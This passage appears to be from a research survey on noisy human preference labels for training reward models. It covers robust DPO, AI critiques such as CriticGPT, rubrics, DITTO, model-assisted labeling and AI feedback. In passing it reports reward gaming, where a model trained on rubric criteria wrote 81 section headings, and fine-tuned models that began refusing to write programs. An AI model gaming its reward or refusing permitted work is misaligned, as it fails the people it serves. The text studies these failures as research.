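Averaging works only if the errors don't depend on what the responses contain. A 10% error rate can mean that one label in ten is wrong on every kind of prompt, or that every label is wrong on a tenth of the prompts. More labels solve the first problem but not the second, because averaging can't correct prompts where most labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that preference data usually has more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts.

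Some consistent biases are harmless, though. A labeler's strictness or generosity cancels out when they compare two responses, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that a systematic shift in the ratings had almost no effect on reward models. A preference for the first response becomes random error if the order is random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that error rates that differ between the two positions are equivalent to a single rate, because a developer can write any pair in either order. The proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on which response is better, so it wouldn't cover a labeler who always favors a reassuring tone.

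Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent labelers in PluriHarms tend to give lower harm scores. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and compared this with the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. The more consistent half of the labelers gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

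The finding is weaker than it sounds because the measure doesn't use repeated questions. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 would look inconsistent, while someone who rates every question on the theme 100 would look perfectly consistent. The measure may therefore partly separate strict labelers from those who distinguish between mild and serious cases. The verdicts also came from panels of only five people, and verdicts from small panels change easily. In the detailed results, the verdicts on 17 prompts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of labelers, but 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering labelers this way would produce better reward models.

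Developers can also try to correct for errors during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that assumes a known rate $\varepsilon$ of reversed labels:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{as labeled}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts what the reversed labels would have contributed on average. The formula breaks down at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, when the labels contain no information. The guide says that real error rates are mostly between 5% and 20%, but in the repeat test a single person's rate was about 20% overall and nearly 30% on slight preferences. The formula also works only if the developer knows the error rate and the rate is the same for every pair.

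*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested label errors that follow a pattern by reversing labels in Anthropic's data so that the data favored shorter responses. With 20% or more of the labels reversed, a method designed to allow for label errors did worse than ordinary direct preference optimization, which makes no allowance for them.

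## Which changes to the labeling task give better labels?

Corrections during training work best when label errors are random. When many labelers make the same mistake, the developer has to change the labeling task instead. Paying labelers more may not be enough, since Beck and colleagues' accuracy bonus made no meaningful difference. Researchers have proposed many other changes but have tested only some of them on preference labels for language models.

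| Change | Weakness it addresses | Tested on preference labels for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers write an answer or criteria before seeing an AI's suggestion | Anchoring | No, only proposed |
| Labelers see an AI's critique | Missed errors | Mostly on finding flaws in single answers |
| Labelers mark good and bad passages | A choice doesn't record its reason | Yes, in one small study |
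| Labelers edit a response | Neither response is good enough | Only as a source of demonstrations |
| Labelers can answer "both wrong" | Both responses share a fault | Already in use on Chatbot Arena |
| Labelers pick the easier of two pairs to compare | Near ties | No, only on recorded behavior |
| A few users write demonstrations | The model's responses are all far from what the user wants | Yes, against one person's comparisons |
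| Experts write criteria and a model applies them | One overall judgment hides many smaller ones | Partly, with criteria that models wrote |
| Labelers check fewer pairs with better tools, and models label the rest | Careless or uninformed choices | Yes |
| Models write the answers or make the comparisons | Cost and human inconsistency | Yes, against each other and against human labels |

### Deciding what matters first

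The simplest protection against anchoring is for labelers to form their own view before reading the responses. For the warfarin question, a labeler could write a short answer or list what a good answer needs. This could also help them notice something that both responses left out.

Writing a full answer before comparing uses up much of the time that comparing saves. At the speeds Wu and colleagues estimated for book passages, reading a passage and making three comparisons takes 7 minutes, and writing a summary first would raise that to 11. But the developer would also get a demonstration, and collecting it separately from the comparisons would bring the total to 13.5 minutes, because two people would have to read the passage. So this design saves some time when the developer wants both kinds of label, but it is a slow way to get comparisons alone.

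Dietz proposes a version with less writing, for evaluating AI systems rather than training them. Experts choose the pieces of information that matter, called nuggets, and a language model only looks for them in the systems' answers. In Dietz's example, an expert reading about the avocado trade highlights a sentence saying that the industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups, and adds a short note. The language model turns the note into a question about how demand for avocados contributed to crime, and the expert can edit the question. The expert also marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

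Before saving a nugget, the expert can preview which answers the model would match to it, with quotes and a grade from 1 to 5. The preview is meant to catch wording that is too narrow to match anything or so broad that it matches everything. Because experts see the effect of a criterion while they can still revise it, the preview also addresses criteria drift, in which people change their standards as they work.

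Experts in this design see the systems' answers before they write any criteria. Dietz argues that people can recognize a good answer but struggle to list everything it should contain without examples. The tool hides the systems' names, and Dietz recommends showing the answers in random order. Both steps reduce favoritism, but they don't help experts notice what every answer is missing. If every system left out the signs of bleeding, the expert might not think of them either. At the end, experts check whether the ranking fits their judgment and can adjust the weights if it doesn't. This check can expose a bad criterion, but adjusting the weights also lets an expert's first impression influence the scores again.

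Dietz describes a working prototype but reports no experiment with it. An experiment with experts would be especially worth running. Schroeder and colleagues found that crowdworkers adopted most of an AI's suggestions, but they left open whether people who know the subject would be anchored less.

### Having an AI look for flaws

A labeler who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin could still choose correctly if a model pointed out the problem and the labeler looked it up. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, who led the 2018 plan for reward modeling, applied the claim that evaluating is easier than producing to this kind of help. He argued that checking whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding the bug in a large program.

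To test whether an AI's help lets evaluators find more flaws, researchers need hard tasks from real use, but they also need to know the right answer. Leike recommended a method he credited to his colleague William Saunders. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each evaluator only one version, because seeing both would reveal the flaw, and count how often evaluators find it with and without an AI's help.

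In 2022, Saunders, Leike and others at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help labelers find flaws in summaries. Some summaries were written by a model, some by people, and some contained a subtle flaw that people had inserted on purpose. Labelers found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read the critiques. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle and said that inserted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A listener pointed out that evaluators might learn to detect signs of tampering rather than the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

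In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4. Labelers inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote critiques as if they had just found the bugs, so the training examples had known answers. OpenAI reported that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it about 60% of the time. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone.

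A critique can become an anchor if the labeler stops looking for other problems. Suppose a labeler would find half of the flaws alone and a critic points out 40% of them, independently of which ones the labeler would find. If the labeler confirms the critic's points and keeps searching, together they find 70%. If the labeler checks only the critic's points, they find 40%, fewer than the labeler would have found alone. A critic that points out 80% would help in either case, raising the share found to 90% if the labeler kept searching and 80% if not.

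Fact-checking experiments suggest that the form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues found that labelers relied too much on an AI's explanations and verdicts, but that search results and quotations helped without causing overreliance. A critique usually reads like an explanation, so it might be safer for the critic to quote the warning about ibuprofen from a drug reference than to state that response B is wrong.

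In comparisons, if the critic finds a flaw in only one response, a hurried labeler may choose the other without reading it. A project could measure this by including some pairs with planted flaws that the critic doesn't mention and checking whether labelers notice them.

Leike hoped to train assistants on tasks that people can judge alone, then use them to help people judge harder tasks. Assistants trained on those harder tasks would help people judge even harder ones, and so on. He said the main open problem was knowing when to trust an assistant on a task that people can't check directly.

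### Marking passages, editing and rejecting both

A choice between two responses doesn't record which parts the labeler liked. CH-Wang and colleagues had labelers highlight passages they liked or disliked in each response, choose reasons from a list, and then pick the better response. The extra work added only 36 seconds to a choice that otherwise took about 7 minutes. Labelers highlighted an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per response.

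The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had written the responses, fix one disliked passage at a time. Each fix produced a new training pair in which the revised response was preferred. Two responses with 4.7 disliked passages each give about 9.4 such pairs, plus the labeler's original choice. That is about 44 seconds of labeling per training pair, though CH-Wang and colleagues warn that different kinds of pairs may not be equally useful.

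Models trained on these pairs answered 40 new prompts, and four people compared the answers. The table shows the resulting Elo scores, where a 400-point gap means that the stronger model should win ten times as often as it loses.

| Training | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1383 |
| Imitating the fully revised responses | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Each response against a version with only the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
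| Each response against its fully revised version | 1612 |
| Every step of the revision | 1634 |

The best method scored 169 points higher than ordinary comparisons, which means it should win against them about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or win rates of about 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but may be small. The model did almost as well (1620) when the number of steps was cut to match the other methods, so the advantage doesn't come mainly from having more pairs.

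The methods differed in their starting models as well as their labels. The models trained on revisions had first learned to imitate the fully revised responses, while the one trained on ordinary comparisons started from the original model. The study also covered only 277 responses and one small model. That may have been too few examples for ordinary comparisons to work well, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that comparisons were worthwhile mainly with larger budgets.

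Still, the method can fix a fault that both responses share. If both warfarin responses called ibuprofen safe, a labeler who knew it wasn't could highlight that advice in each, and training would then favor the corrected version. A missing warning is harder to mark because there are no words to highlight, though labelers could add written comments. The method can't help when the labeler doesn't know that the advice is wrong.

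Labelers can also edit the response themselves. This gives the developer both a demonstration and a comparison, with the edited version preferred to the original. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that editing often takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to do at scale, so they had the model do the rewriting. Editors may also leave in errors that they would never have written themselves, as the students who corrected parsers' output did.

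A "both wrong" button is probably the easiest way to record that two responses share a fault. Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, lets voters choose "Both are bad", and its published data keeps these votes separate from ordinary ties. When Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of reward models, they had language models mark responses to questions with objective answers as correct or incorrect before a labeler compared them. This would show when both responses were wrong, but it also lets the labeler see an AI's judgment. When labelers couldn't decide which response in a pair was better, the team discarded the pair.

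### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Asking labelers to compare pairs that are too similar wastes their time. Robotics researchers have studied this more directly than language model developers have. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants judged which of two robot behaviors was closer to a given target. They called about 60% of pairs indistinguishable when the behaviors were very similar, and none once the difference was large enough. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right at the higher levels.

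A developer could simply choose pairs that the reward model expects to be easy, but a label that only confirms what the reward model already predicts teaches it little. A better rule is to look for questions that are hard for the reward model and easy for the person. Information gain measures this:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \operatorname{mean}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preferences})\big]$$

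Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the reward model's uncertainty about which response the labeler will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the labeler's preferences were known, averaged over the model's distribution of possible preferences. Suppose the reward model predicts a 50% chance of either response being chosen in each of two pairs. In the first pair, one response gives a blunt warning and the other a gentle one. The model is uncertain which kind labelers prefer, but they would choose firmly whichever it is, so the gain is 1 bit. In the second pair, the responses differ by one synonym and any labeler would be guessing, so the gain is 0.

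*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) tested this rule with 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a real robot. After each question, participants rated how easy it had been to choose. They found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by an older rule, which was designed to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. The older rule produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

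Easier questions don't always give more useful labels. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared choices that included an "About Equal" option with a slider that recorded how strongly people preferred one behavior. People found the choices slightly but consistently easier. Overall, the researchers concluded that learning from the slider data gave significantly better reward functions, though in their tests with people the resulting behavior didn't score significantly differently.

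*Comparing Comparisons* proposes asking people which of two pairs is easier to compare, then having them judge only that pair. If a labeler finds A and B easier to compare than C and D, the gap between A's and B's scores is probably larger than the gap between C's and D's. An ordinary choice shows only which score is higher, so a reward model needs many choices on similar pairs to estimate the gap. The researchers report promising results on standard benchmarks and expect the questions to take less mental effort.

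These studies used recordings of behavior, which people can take in within seconds. With long written answers, a labeler would have to read four responses to judge one pair, and the extra reading could take more time than an easier choice saves. A pair can also feel easy for the wrong reason. A labeler who didn't know about warfarin might find the two warfarin answers very easy to compare because the dangerous one is much warmer, and would then confidently choose it.

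### Going back to writing

A few written answers can sometimes teach a model more than hundreds of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method for adapting a model to one person's taste, such as how they write email.

The user provides fewer than ten demonstrations, and the model first trains briefly to imitate them. It then writes several answers to each of the same prompts, and training treats the user's answer as better than all of them. Four demonstrations with ten model answers each give 40 comparisons without anyone judging a pair. The process repeats with the updated model. Training also treats answers from later versions as better than answers from earlier ones, on the assumption that the model is improving. Direct preference optimization trains the model on all of these pairs.

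In one study, 16 people each wrote four emails as demonstrations, with drafts from GPT-4 that they could edit or ignore. They then compared emails from five methods on new tasks without knowing which method had written each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, imitation alone won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the user's emails as examples won 51.6%, and GPT-4 with instructions written by the participants won 46.9%. Participants often changed almost half of the text in GPT-4's drafts, which suggests that they didn't simply accept what they saw, though we can't tell what they would have written without a draft.

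Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with preference labels directly. One researcher wrote four demonstrations and labeled 500 pairs of the model's answers. Training on 500 pairs from the original model brought no improvement, because none of its answers resembled what the researcher wanted. Even a model first trained on the demonstrations needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO. He and colleagues' labelers took just under a minute per choice, and at that speed 500 comparisons would take nearly 8 hours.

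The researchers call this test preliminary because its only participant was one of the method's developers. The task also suits demonstrations unusually well, because a person is by definition the best source for their own style. DITTO relies on the assumption that the person's answer is better than the model's, which can be false on questions of fact. If a labeler's demonstration wrongly said that an occasional ibuprofen was fine, DITTO would treat it as better than every correct answer the model wrote. Such errors are likely to become more common as models improve.

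The training also made some models forget other skills and refuse to write programs, although the researchers avoided this by using the adapted version only for the tasks it had learned. Training with seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for imitation alone.

Experts can also write rubrics instead of answers, and give each criterion a weight. One simple score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

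where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $m_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Things to avoid have negative weights. A pharmacist might give 5 points for warning the patient not to combine the drugs without advice, 2 for suggesting paracetamol, 2 for listing the signs of bleeding, and −5 for saying that an occasional dose is safe. The blunt warfarin answer would get 7 of 9 points, or 0.78, and the friendly one would get −0.56. The rubric also records that the blunt answer is missing the signs of bleeding, which a choice between the two can't do.

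The pharmacist writes the rubric once, and a model can then use it to score any number of answers to that question. Developers can use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the expert's work helps train on more answers than a single comparison would. But the rubric covers only what the expert thought of, and each new question needs a new one. Heavy training on a few criteria can also produce answers that meet them in unhelpful ways, as when Geng and colleagues' model learned to prefer section headings and wrote 81 of them.

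The evidence that rubrics give better judgments is mixed. Liu and colleagues report results for two LMUnit models, which break a request into requirements and check each one. On RewardBench 2, a difficult test of reward models, they averaged 80.5 and 82.1. Only Skywork's two best models scored higher in the comparison, at 84.1 and 86.5. The better LMUnit model also beat Skywork's main model on factual questions, by 87.2 to 84.6. But models wrote the LMUnit criteria, so these results are weak evidence about criteria written by experts. People don't necessarily judge better with an expert's rubric. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers picked out the stronger work less often with a rubric than by comparing two pieces directly.

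### Fewer human labels, checked more carefully

Liu and colleagues asked people for better comparisons rather than more of them, and had models label the rest. They started with 40 million existing pairs from public sources, most of them containing model-written text, and kept 26 million after checking.

Fewer than 20 trained labelers worked on the project, including some of the researchers. Before a labeler saw a pair, a language model had described the type of task, how controversial it was, what a good answer should include, and how to judge that particular pair. Labelers could consult search engines and language models but weren't allowed to let a model decide.

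These labels then guided the models that labeled the other pairs. After each round, the team tested its reward model on pairs that people had checked. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system retrieved eight similar unchecked pairs. For each pair it got right, the system retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, where $p$ was the probability the model had given to the correct choice. For example, it retrieved three pairs when $p$ was 70% and one when $p$ was 95%. Language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of pairs without people.

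The team tested what each part of the human work added by training reward models on labels from three versions of the task.

| What labelers had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the model's description of the task and guidance for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full checking procedure, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

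The same labelers worked on a different set of pairs for each version. In a check beforehand, models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. The gain of 0.4 points from plain comparisons could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is probably real. In a separate test, having language models filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points.

This is the best evidence that changing the labeling task can improve preference labels, but it doesn't show which change mattered most. The full procedure included more rules as well as search and language models. For objective questions, labelers also saw verdicts that models had prepared to save time. Some labelers may have followed these verdicts without much checking, which would still have raised the benchmark scores if the verdicts were usually right.

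The team also had people and models relabel the checked pairs. On objective pairs, people without language models matched 81% of the original labels, language models alone matched 75%, and models that used similar human labels as examples matched 93%. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the last method, because people had made the original labels with help from language models. Agreement was lower on subjective pairs, at 76% for people alone, 63% for models alone and 84% for models with human examples.

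People and models together produced far more labels than people could have alone. The team labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, these would have cost between about $8,000 and $80,000. The final dataset was more than 200 times as large as the set of pairs that people checked. Quality mattered more than quantity here, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model. After training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the previous best public one, which had 70 billion.

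Labelers prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and followed written guidance about what a good answer should have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. Mental health answers like those on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed would probably get less attention in such a dataset, or the guidance would settle the disagreement before anyone labeled them.

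### Replacing people with models

Models can write demonstrations or make comparisons themselves, and both are much cheaper than human work. It isn't obvious which a developer should buy. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared the two in 2024. (Archit Sharma, who led this project, is not the Sharma who led the study of sycophancy.)

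At the time, many public models learned first from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from comparisons made by GPT-4, a stronger model, and the comparisons seemed to help a great deal. The researchers repeated this process with several base models, and GPT-4's comparisons usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, with no comparisons, did as well or better. Adding GPT-4's comparisons after that brought little or no further gain. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

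Much of the gain that people had credited to AI feedback therefore came from replacing a weaker teacher with a stronger one. The researchers illustrated why with a simulation of a model that could give 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers were typically better than 80% of them and the student's better than 40%. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly accurate comparisons of the student's own answers, because the student rarely gave an answer good enough to learn from. The selection formula gives a similar result. If quality follows a bell curve, the student is about 1.1 standard deviations behind the teacher. Always choosing the better of two answers gains 0.56 standard deviations, so the student would need about two rounds to catch up.

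The test may have favored imitation, though, because GPT-4 was both teacher and judge. Shaikh and colleagues warn that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favor text that resembles a language model's, so a student that copied its style could have scored well partly for that reason. Sharma and colleagues point out that the setup should also have favored the comparisons, because GPT-4 had made those too. These results don't show which advantage was larger, and human judges would have given a fairer test.

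The researchers also suggest that comparing answers can cost more than writing one when a model does the work, because the model has to read both answers. With a 100-token question and two 400-token answers, a judge processes about 900 tokens and a writer only 500. But companies usually charge several times more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, the comparison costs as much as reading 900 tokens and the written answer as much as reading 1,700. The comparison would then be cheaper, unless the judge writes a long explanation before choosing.

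Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human labels. Writing detailed answers is hard work, and labelers who have to write many of them may not write their best, but they may still prefer detailed answers when they compare. Comparisons can therefore improve a model beyond the human-written answers it was trained on, even if they add little when GPT-4 wrote the answers.

Imitation also needs a stronger model to copy. A company that trains the strongest model has none, so it has to get new information from people, from checks such as software tests, or from its own model's judgments. Dietz warns that when a model judges answers from a similar model, answers can score well for sounding like a language model instead of giving users what they need. If both models treated occasional ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, the judge would approve the dangerous answer every time,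 and collecting more comparisons from it would not reveal the mistake.
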